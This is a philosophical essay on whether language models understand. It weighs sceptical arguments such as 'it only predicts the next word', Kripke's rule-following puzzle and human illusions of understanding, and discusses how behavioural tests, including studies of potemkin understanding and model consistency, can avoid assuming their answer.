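A lack of shared biology can justify asking for more evidence from a machine without using a different standard. Suppose a certain conversation is 20 times as likely with something that understands as with something that doesn't. If you were already 90% sure that a person understood, the conversation should make you more than 99% sure. If you thought there was only a 1% chance that a machine understood, the same conversation should raise that to about 17%. Two more conversations that gave independent evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a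 lack of shared biology can delay the conclusion without blocking it, unless you start at zero.

It is also unclear which biological similarities matter. Grzankowski and colleagues say that having skin or a circulatory system seems irrelevant to having a mind. Brains obviously matter in people, but Harnad points out that neuroscientists don't know how brains produce minds. He suspects that most of us are right to feel that computers work in the wrong way, but he admits that the feeling isn't based on knowing what the right way is.

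Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that if something talks as though it has a mind, we should assume it has one unless we find a good reason to think the appearance is misleading. Most sceptics could accept this, because they believe they have such a reason. Vannacci's reason is that we know how language models work.

### Vannacci's two black boxes

Vannacci's letter to *Nature* is the clearest example of what the second form of the charge is aimed at, which is granting understanding only where the mechanism behind a behaviour is unknown. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes, meaning devices that we can judge only by what comes out of them. He calls this symmetry "fictitious", because only one of the boxes is black. His argument can be set out like this:

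1. If a known mechanism is enough to explain a system's behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to say that the system understands.
2. Language models have such a mechanism, the statistical optimisation of token prediction.
3. People don't. Scientists do not yet fully understand how the human mind works, and no rival explanation of people's intelligent behaviour is available.
4. So good answers are a reason to credit people with understanding, but not language models.

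Engineers know less about the procedures inside a model than step 2 suggests. Even if step 2 were true, the argument would still have a problem, because the words "not yet" in step 3 describe the present state of neuroscience, which could improve.

Suppose neuroscientists can trace every event from the moment Maria hears someone ask for the capital of France to the movement of the muscles she uses to say "Paris". Each event is electrical, chemical or mechanical, and the word "understanding" appears nowhere in the account. This known mechanism is enough to explain her behaviour, so by step 1, her answer no longer gives us any reason to think that she understood the question.

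Hardly anyone would accept this. The discovery changed nothing in Maria's head, so if she understood the question before it, she still understands it. It would also be strange if learning more about her forced us to stop believing that she understood. But if her answer is still a good reason to credit her with understanding, step 1 is false, and a known mechanism doesn't rule out understanding in a language model either.

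This problem already arises today, not only in the distant future. If scientists from another planet had worked out how the human brain works centuries ago, then by Vannacci's rule nothing we say or do would give them any reason to think that we understand anything. They would know everything we know about ourselves and a good deal more, so we should trust their judgment over ours. So if we accepted the rule, merely believing that there is such an explanation to find should already make us doubt that anybody understands anything.

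Vannacci could avoid this by holding, as Feser would, that neuroscience will never be complete because the intellect is immaterial. But the letter doesn't mention an immaterial intellect, and a reader of *Nature* who accepts its argument probably wouldn't expect it to depend on one. He could also say, plausibly, that a complete neuroscience would have to include understanding, because it would identify some pattern of activity in Maria's brain as her understanding of the question. But then researchers might find a corresponding pattern in a language model, and nobody could rule this out just by saying that the model has a mechanism.

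Harnad thinks the problem is worse than this. Physicists believe in things they can't observe, such as superstrings, when a theory wouldn't work without them. But a theory that explained everything about Maria's brain would work just as well if she had no mind and only behaved as though she did. If we attributed minds only where we needed them to explain behaviour, we couldn't attribute one to Maria. Harnad concludes that we give other people the benefit of the doubt and have no grounds for refusing it to a robot that can do everything they can.

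His point is mainly about whether Maria feels anything. It is weaker if understanding means having the right internal model, because with a complete neuroscience we could presumably determine whether her brain represents France as having a capital.

### Whether people set the standard

Vannacci's best defence is his undeveloped remark that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon "from which the very concept of intelligence is ...". The same could be true of understanding. People learned the word by applying it to one another, so perhaps no discovery about neurons could show that Maria fails to understand a simple question. Similarly, when chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they explained what the water in rivers was without giving anyone a reason to doubt that it was water.

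This deals with Maria but gives up step 1, because a known mechanism no longer counts against her understanding. Vannacci would have to object to what a language model's mechanism is like, rather than to our knowing it. If "understanding" works like "water", a model understands only if its workings resemble ours in the respects that matter. Vannacci himself says that our own workings are not fully understood, and until they are, nobody can say whether a model's workings resemble them in those respects.

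The word "understanding" might work like "eye". People first used "eye" for eyes like their own, but a fly's compound eye, with its thousands of tiny lenses, is an eye too because of what it does for the fly. Some other words that started with familiar examples turned out to depend on what a thing is made of. So we can't tell which kind of word "understanding" is just from the fact that people were the first examples.

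The defence does support a more modest claim. If people are the standard examples of things that understand, we need an argument to show that machines understand, but not to show that people do. Chen and colleagues could accept that, since they offered an argument for machines.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The everyday version of Vannacci's argument is that a chatbot only predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever called this dismissal the "Just an X" fallacy, and Millière and Buckner call it the *redescription fallacy*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines the fallacy as arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity simply because we can also describe what it does in lower-level, less impressive terms. You can describe a piano as a collection of hammers that strike strings, but pianos still produce harmony. You can also describe a brain as a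 collection of neurons that fire.

The blogger jacktlab described people in the same way, calling a human being "a system of probabilistic muscle movements through neural action potentials". A reader objected that this is false because people weigh reasons and decide based on them, and that we can know this through introspection. Introspection may show that we weigh reasons, but it can't show that neurons don't do the weighing, because nobody can introspect their own neurons.

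We can infer from a low-level description of a system that it lacks a capacity if we also have evidence that nothing fitting the description could have that capacity. Such evidence sometimes exists. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. These show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve certain problems unless engineers change the design or the way they run the model. A sceptic could use such a proof to deny that a model has a particular ability. But "it predicts the next word" is a description, and the sceptic still has to show that nothing that fits it could understand a story.

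In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner identify two mistakes in the usual argument. It leaves out the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. A critic could get around the first point by saying that the model now predicts the words human raters would like. The second is harder to avoid. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring animals that left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that a woman proving a theorem is only reproducing.

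Another problem is that the phrase "it predicted a token" fits a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, notes that users wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token; they want the one that makes the joke funny or the advice useful. If a model completes "17 × 23 =" with the correct answer, 391, the phrase is true, but it would be equally true if the model had answered 381.

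### When a model's history explains its answers

Grzankowski and colleagues examine a more careful relative of this argument, which they call the *etiological strategy* because etiology is the study of causes. A sceptic who uses it cites facts about how developers trained a model, or how the model produces its output, to show that its answers aren't evidence of the ability they seem to display. In one version, the sceptic says that we don't need understanding to explain the answers because the training explains them already. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this works only if two conditions hold:

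- *Competition:* accepting the explanation in terms of training means rejecting the one in terms of understanding.
- *Better explanation:* the explanation in terms of training is the better of the two.

A physical explanation of an action often doesn't compete with an explanation that cites the person's wishes or thoughts. If Maria raises her arm in a restaurant, a doctor can explain it by the nerves and muscles involved, a friend can explain it by her wish to get the waiter's attention, and both are right. So anyone who thinks that an AI system's matrix multiplication rules out understanding has to say the same about human neurons, or explain why the two cases differ.

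An explanation in terms of training may not compete either, because predicting the next word includes many different tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", which they say is both a logical reasoning task and a prediction task. The example is unconvincing because it is so famous that a model could complete it from memory. But with invented names and an unfamiliar property, a model would have to do something equivalent to the reasoning to predict the right word reliably.

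When the explanations do compete, simplicity decides between them only if they are equally good in other ways, so it isn't enough for the sceptic to say that the training explanation is simpler. Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children who understand what Sally believes say that she will look in the basket. If a model gives that answer because it can keep track of beliefs, it should also do well with a new story about a spy and a stolen letter. We can't tell whether it will just from knowing that it learned to predict text. A sceptic who expects it to fail is relying on a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, and that hypothesis can turn out to be wrong.

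The strategy works in some cases. People often write about their pains and joys, so a model could learn to produce the words "I feel sad" from their writing without feeling anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this plausibly explains such reports completely, and that it competes with the idea that the model is conscious. By the same reasoning, a model's statement that it understands a contract is very weak evidence that it does, because people often write that they understand contracts. A correct answer about an unfamiliar contract is much better evidence, since that answer isn't in the model's training text.

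Another version of the strategy is to argue that a model's history rules out understanding, however good its answers are. Bender and her colleagues say a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls across sand. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so the line isn't in itself a picture of him.

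A language model is more closely connected to Churchill than the ant is. If Churchill had been thin and bearded, the ant would have traced the same line, but people would have written different things about him, and a model that learned from their writing would describe him differently. Whether that is enough for the model's words to be about Churchill depends on what kind of causal history is required.

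An argument from history has an advantage over Vannacci's because it doesn't apply to people. However much neuroscientists discover, Maria will still have learned to talk by talking to others. But its defenders have to show that the history is necessary and that models lack it, and Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they can do either. They say that cognitive science is too young to settle what is necessary for what, and that further training on people's ratings may teach a model to represent what its readers think and want. That possibility is a reason not to assume that models can't do this, but it isn't evidence that they do.

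### What ignorance of the mechanism shows

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) think the larger mistake is to treat models as mysterious at all. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that scientists do know how these networks work, because engineers designed their structure, know what they are for and chose the mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. They also argue that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", does things that nobody can predict, so unpredictability does not make neural networks special. They call it "mysticism" to say that nobody understands such systems, and they think such claims help to sell AI.

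The blogger kripken, using Marr's scheme as Keller and Eisenmann did, replies that this leaves out the procedure a network follows. If you want to beat a chess program, it hardly helps to know that it plays chess and to have the computer in front of you. It helps a great deal to know that it looks only three moves ahead, because you can then prepare a threat that takes four. Engineers who train a neural network to play chess don't set how far it looks ahead, so they have to investigate the trained network to find out. Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one artificial neuron shouldn't amount to understanding thousands. kripken answers that physicists understood billiard balls before they had a theory of how huge numbers of colliding particles behave, and that they still learned something from the theory.

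kripken is right that an important part of the explanation is missing. But this gives no support to people who infer a mind from the gap, and kripken doesn't claim that it does. The thought that we understand neither consciousness nor neural networks, and that the networks might therefore be conscious, is in kripken's words "wildly speculative".

The reversed "God of the gaps" charge, that believers infer understanding merely because nobody can explain a model's behaviour, is fair when it applies. Our ignorance would be evidence that a model understands only if we were less likely to be able to explain a model that understands than one that doesn't. But a network with billions of parameters would be hard to explain either way. Our judgments of whether people understand don't rest on ignorance of how their brains work. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, but he could presumably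 still tell which of his pupils had followed an argument. The woman whose chatbot found an unmentioned grief in her poem should ask whether the lines support that reading, and whether the chatbot would find grief in any poem she showed it. Whether an expert could explain how the chatbot works doesn't matter for this purpose.

### Addition and quaddition

Some doubts about machines apply to people even if nobody ever explains the brain. The best-known example comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains how it begins. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A "bizarre skeptic" then suggests that in the past you used "plus" to mean *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are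 below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. Kripke asked what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition.

Your earlier sums don't settle which rule you meant, because they fit both. You might say that you meant to count the two groups together, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Appealing to a thought instead of a word doesn't help, because the problem arises for anything that has content, including thoughts. You could say that you meant addition because you are disposed to answer 125. But you are probably also disposed to make mistakes in long columns of figures, and nobody would say that you therefore meant a rule that makes those mistakes correct.

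A language model has also learned from a limited number of sums. If a critic says that it can't mean addition because those sums fit countless other rules, the same argument applies to every schoolchild. To use it against machines alone, the critic needs an explanation of how people mean addition that doesn't extend to machines. Some philosophers think that meaning something is a basic mental state that can't be explained in other terms, and perhaps models don't have such states. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, suggested that we say someone means addition when their answers agree well enough with everyone else's, and a model could meet that standard. The parallel shows that Kripke's puzzle doesn't by itself separate people from machines, but not that any machine means addition.

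Experiments can settle the ordinary doubt about whether a model has learned to add. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. They checked whether models gave the same answer when the two numbers were swapped and could still add when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. A model that relied on how sums usually look would probably fail these tests.

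No such test could answer Kripke's sceptic. Comparing 68 + 57 with 57 + 68 wouldn't expose quaddition, because both would give 5. Checking the answer to 68 + 57 would expose it, because 5 is wrong, but the sceptic could then propose another rule that departs from addition only at some sum nobody has tried. Yan and colleagues' range contains about 3 × 10³⁸ ordered pairs of numbers, so there will always be an untried sum. The same is true of a child's arithmetic test, so a teacher who is satisfied with a few dozen varied sums from a pupil can't cite Kripke as a reason to reject a much longer test of a machine.

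### How well people understand a zip

People also understand less than they think. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked, tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

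Participants rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found the effect again in three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants. In the first, people lowered their rating for a device by about 0.3 standard deviations after trying to explain it, a modest drop but much too consistent to be due to chance. People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question anyway, so the other two experiments included a comparison group that got a passage about a bedroom and explained nothing.

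Meyers and colleagues also found that after trying to explain a zip, people said they knew less about how snow forms. They can't have discovered a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zips, so some of the drop in their reported understanding of the zip may come from a general loss of confidence. The size of that drop therefore isn't an exact measure of how much they had overestimated their understanding of the zip.

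*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's explanations of how things work as "remarkably coarse", full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. If a muddled answer about how a toilet flushes shows that a model understands nothing about toilets, it shows the same about many people.

But people can understand zips and toilets without being able to explain how they work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work, partly because "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who can't explain a zip can still fasten one, and knows to ease it back when it catches on the lining. On an ability-based account, this person understands quite a lot about zips. The experiments show only that people lack one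 kind of understanding, and to show that, the researchers had to be able to tell good explanations from bad ones.

The illusion of explanatory depth weakens arguments that rely on how understanding feels, such as the claim that people know by introspection that they grasp how things work while a machine only produces plausible descriptions. It doesn't refute Searle, who relied on introspection only to know that he could follow a story about a hamburger in English and not in Chinese. A person can be right about that even while greatly overestimating how well they understand the way a zip works.

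People may also feel that they understand something because they know where to find the answer. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that someone can mistake what a search engine or an AI could tell them for something they know. Relying on what others know is, in a way, a normal part of expertise, and Keil thinks science succeeds partly because scientists learn to do it. If a doctor may look up a drug's side effects before answering, a fair comparison with an AI model would let the model look them up too, or make both answer from memory.

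## How a behavioural test could avoid assuming its answer

Suppose a chatbot gets every question right on a probability exam. One teacher says that nothing could pass such an exam without understanding probability, so the chatbot understands it. Another says that computers only follow rules about symbols, so the exam shows how far something can get without understanding.

The first teacher has assumed that the exam requires understanding, which people who suspect memorisation or shallow cues deny. The second has defined understanding so that no computer can have it, and would have given the same verdict whatever the score. Both have made the test circular, because their verdicts follow from what they already believed about who or what can understand.

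A fair test would have to avoid both assumptions. This looks hard, because checking whether an exam measures understanding seems to require another way of telling who understands, and that would need checking too. Physicists once had the same problem with measuring temperature.

### Thermometers before anyone could check them

Early thermometer makers could mark the liquid's level in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the space between into 100 equal degrees. But different liquids expand differently, so thermometers filled with different liquids gave the same readings only at the two marked points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

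NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why nobody could simply check which was right. Experimenters can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, such as the length of a column of mercury, using a law that connects the two. To test that law, they would have to compare lengths with temperatures, but they need the law to work out the temperatures. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means having to do with laws). In a test of understanding, the score corresponds to the length of the mercury column.

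Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem in 1772 by mixing water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50 degrees, and he could calculate the temperatures of other mixtures too. A mercury thermometer came closest to his calculations, reading 38.6 at a calculated 40 degrees, while an alcohol one read 33.7. But De Luc's argument had the same weakness as the first teacher's. He had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. The chemist John Dalton later denied this, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

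Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, assumed less. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when his air thermometer read 350 degrees, one made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 of a degree, even near 340. The comparison relied only on the principle that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, so Regnault needed no theory of heat.

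If two thermometers in the same place disagree, an experimenter can tell that something is wrong without knowing the true temperature. Likewise, if a model gives incompatible answers when the same question is worded differently, we can tell that something is wrong before we have settled what understanding is. Agreement isn't enough to show that an instrument works, though, since two thermometers stuck at 20 would also agree.

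### Checking a test against everything else

Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*, which an episode of The HPS Podcast describes as beginning from an imperfect position and using the results to correct the starting point. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), had already used the thermometer to illustrate something similar. People first judged heat by touch. Mercury roughly agreed with touch but gave steadier results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand, and by then disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer.

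Cronbach and Meehl asked how psychologists could do the same for a *construct*, an attribute such as anxiety that they assume people have but can't observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In one of their examples, students who score high on a test sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students hate to fail.

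The two explanations predict different results elsewhere. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. In the example, scores correlate moderately with tenseness and the effect of the shocks, and hardly at all with career aims. None of these comparisons is a perfect measure of anxiety, so the case for the test depends on how well the results as a whole fit the anxiety explanation. Cronbach and Meehl insist that researchers set out this inference in "explicit, public steps".

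They add that people can't validate a test together unless they roughly agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may persuade only one of them that a test measures it. Believers and sceptics about AI often disagree in this way about what "understanding" means.

Cronbach and Meehl's remark about coaching also applies to AI. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and her schoolwork improves too, the test still measures something worth knowing. If only the score rises, the test has poor validity. If a developer trains a model on old law exams, and the model's exam score rises but its advice on new cases doesn't improve, the exam no longer measures the model's grasp of law.

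Psychologists often skip this work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. So it isn't enough to give a model a respected psychological test and report the score.

### A good pupil who thought that 2/10 was 1.2

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old American boy who was well ahead of most of his class. In Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), pupils worked alone through printed exercises and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. His teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

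Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny wrote 1.2. He had added the top and bottom numbers to get 12 and put in a decimal point. In the same way, 5/10 became 1.5 and 429/100 became 5.29. He turned both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5 and saw nothing wrong with that.

Benny had another rule for placing the decimal point. He counted the digits after the points in the question and put the same number after the point in his answer. This works for multiplication, and it gave him 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. He also used it for addition, so he thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. A test on multiplying decimals would have shown nothing wrong. When he scored below 80%, he studied the pattern of the correct answers and changed his own to match. He agreed that finding answers was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

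Erlwanger discovered all this from Benny's behaviour alone, by asking him new questions and having him explain his answers. He didn't assume that passing the tests required understanding, and he had no theory implying that boys like Benny couldn't understand decimals. Each explanation also gave him a prediction to check. For example, a boy who adds the top and bottom of a fraction will get the next one wrong in a predictable way, as Benny did.

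Benny would have passed Regnault's test, because he applied his rules consistently and didn't change his answers under pressure. So a test of understanding needs to check both for consistency and for answers that a plausible wrong rule would produce.

Physics teachers built such a test, the *Force Concept Inventory*, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has about 30 multiple-choice questions on force and motion that require no calculation. One is about a heavy truck that hits a small car. By Newton's third law, each pushes on the other equally hard, but many students who can solve textbook problems with that law say that the truck pushes harder. Most of the wrong options come from mistakes that students really make. When Eric Mazur gave an earlier version to his physics class at Harvard, one student asked him whether to answer according to what he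 had taught them or the way they usually thought about such things.

An ordinary exam might not show whether a student had understood Newton or memorised a procedure. The inventory separates these possibilities by including among the choices the answer that a student with the everyday idea of force would pick.

### What apes know about seeing

Researchers who study animal minds have faced a harder version of this problem. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. One piece of food lay in the open, and a barrier hid another from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. It seemed to understand what its rival could see.

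Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that the chimpanzee might only have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has a clear line to". A chimpanzee can't observe another's seeing, so it has to work from an observable cue, such as where the other's eyes point, and a rule about that cue would produce the same choice. Robert Lurz called this the *logical problem*. More experiments of the same type wouldn't help, because both explanations lead us to expect the same result.

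Sceptics could make the same objection to any correct answer by supposing that the model used some feature of the wording that correlates with correct answers. If they never say which feature, no result can count against them. But anyone who treats the first successful experiment as proof that the model understands has assumed that the task requires understanding.

In 1998, Cecilia Heyes suggested a test that could avoid assuming its answer. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that differ in colour and finds that it can see through only one pair. Researchers then observe how it treats someone else who wears them. It has never watched anyone behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how people who wear them act. It has to apply what it learned about its own seeing to someone else.

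In 2019 Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues did something similar with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes learned at close range that they could see through it, and others that they couldn't. All of them then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man was behind such a barrier. The apes that had learned they couldn't see through the barrier tended to look towards where the man had last seen the object, as though they expected him to search there. A critic can still invent a behavioural rule that fits these results, but the apes would have had little chance to learn it. For a language model, the equivalent is an invented object or material that appears nowhere in its training text.

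### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition

Erlwanger could question Benny for as long as he liked, but he never had to say how many right answers would have satisfied him. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, give a definition that requires a number. They were tired of disputes in which one side insists that understanding needs a world model and the other denies it. Their definition applies to people and machines alike, and it has these parts:

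- *The scope* is the subject in question, which they define as a set of questions Q together with a probability that each one comes up.
- *The answers* form a set A, which includes "I don't know".
- *The scoring function* S gives every answer to every question a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*.
- *The passing grade* PG is the average score that the system must reach, for example 0.7.
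- *The limit on ridiculous answers* RID is the highest acceptable probability of giving one, and should be very small.

A system understands the scope if and only if it meets two conditions when q is a question drawn at random from the scope and ans(q) is the system's answer:

1. The average of S(q, ans(q)) is at least PG.
2. The probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 is at most RID.

Wrong answers are therefore acceptable if there aren't too many, but absurd ones have to be very rare. "I don't know" would score badly as an answer to 1 + 1, but in 2024 it would have been an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, a famous question about computation that nobody had settled.

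Leyton-Brown and Shoham openly adopt this ability-based account. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience will reject the definition, but it doesn't decide the result in advance, since a machine or a person could pass or fail. An enormous lookup table would understand by this definition, although the counting argument rules out building one for any large scope.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham go too far when they say that a system's internal workings provide no useful information beyond how well it answers. Someone who knows that LOOK-UP only has entries for whole seconds can predict that it will fail at 2.5 seconds without asking it. They rely on the same sort of inference themselves when they point out that if a system gives its procedure for multiplication, and we can check that it uses the procedure every time, we no longer need to ask it thousands of multiplication questions.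 Benny's explanations were useful to Erlwanger in this way, although they revealed that Benny misunderstood the mathematics.

### How long a clean run has to be

Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the limit on ridiculous answers to give a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one. If each answer has probability RID of being ridiculous, that chance is (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.95 when RID is about 0.0005. They use 0.00052, or roughly one answer in 1,900.

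Suppose a model answers 1,000 random questions and none of its answers is ridiculous. This sounds convincing, but a model whose true rate is r has a clean run of n questions with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A model exactly at the limit would therefore manage 1,000 clean answers about 59% of the time. To be 95% confident, we have to rule out every rate at which a clean run would still happen more than 5% of the time. After n clean answers, the highest rate we can't rule out is

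1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean answers in a row | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Within the limit of 0.00052? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | Yes |

After 1,000 questions with no ridiculous answers, the true rate of ridiculous answers could still be nearly six times the limit. Showing that the rate is within the limit would take about 5,760 questions with no ridiculous answers, or more questions if there were any. With three ridiculous answers in 10,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.0009, which is also above the limit.

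Checking the average score takes far fewer questions than checking for ridiculous answers, because ridiculous answers are supposed to be rare. A system that averages 0.9 on 100 questions has a true average of at least 0.81 at the same confidence, which is above a passing grade of 0.7.

No person could sit an exam of 10,000 questions, and having people grade it would cost $100,000 at the $10 per answer that Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest. They also allow people to add to the list of ridiculous answers after seeing what a system says. This stops developers from training a model to avoid a published list, but it also lets a hostile examiner count any ordinary mistake as ridiculous. It would be fairer for graders to judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

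In June 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models met their definition only for very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, because the models gave ridiculous answers too often on anything broader. Applying the same definition to a newer model may give a different result.

### Why an exam for people may not work on a model

The Force Concept Inventory detects students' misunderstandings because its designers knew what mistakes students make. A machine might make mistakes that no student makes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this worry precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

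Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why short exams work on people. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a question or two will expose the mistake. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and examiners can choose questions that rule these out. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of such questions a *keystone*. Any person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must have the right idea of the concept.

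The same inference works for a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. If they don't, a model could answer the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and when they asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme.

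The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used definitions as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. They also got about 28% of questions wrong when deciding whether something was an example of the concept, which the study reports as a 55% failure rate on a scale where 100% is as bad as guessing.

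A correct definition is a weak keystone, because pupils can recite definitions they don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried including some questions about examples in the keystone, which helped only a little. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a system that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time. They also didn't give the tasks to people. They say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but a comparison group would have been much better evidence.

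Their test of consistency avoids most of these problems. They asked a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or for something that wasn't one. Then, in a separate conversation, they showed the model its answer and asked whether it was an example of the concept. As with Regnault's thermometers, a contradiction shows that something is wrong, even without an answer key. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, whereas o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning first, did so in fewer than 2%.

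An inconsistency doesn't show where the mistake is, though. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered that they were third cousins, and then did not accept that answer when grading it. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading.

All these models are now old, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini is a reason not to assume that current models fail as often. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the figures. Anyone who wants to use a human exam to test a machine's understanding first has to check that the machine can't pass it with a misunderstanding that no person would have.

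### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models contradict themselves less, but they still do so on some simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

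The best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If Astra's errors were random slips spread evenly over the exam, we would expect a lower score, only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), since it was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. But Astra got 97.5% of the questions right on all of four tries and 97.9% right on at least one. It nearly always got a given question right or nearly always got it wrong, so its errors are blind spots rather than lapses of attention.

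The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried the original question in each family, and Kelly and colleagues kept only families where at least three succeeded. Even on those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. Nobody asked a person to answer 16 questions from one family. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time, though real errors probably aren't independent.

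The scores also don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. When writing the original questions, Kelly and colleagues looked for ones that made at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. This is a good method for finding weaknesses, but they say that the questions aren't a uniform sample of everyday ones.

Suppose that a subject consists of 10,000 questions and a model always fails the same 100. It understands 99% of the subject, in the sense of being able to answer the questions, but it would score zero on an exam made up of those 100. A second model that fails only 100 other questions would get full marks on that exam without being any better overall.

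Some questions will also qualify for the exam by chance. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers per question. If every answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of ordinary questions will produce at least one wrong answer and qualify. Many of these will look easy when retested.

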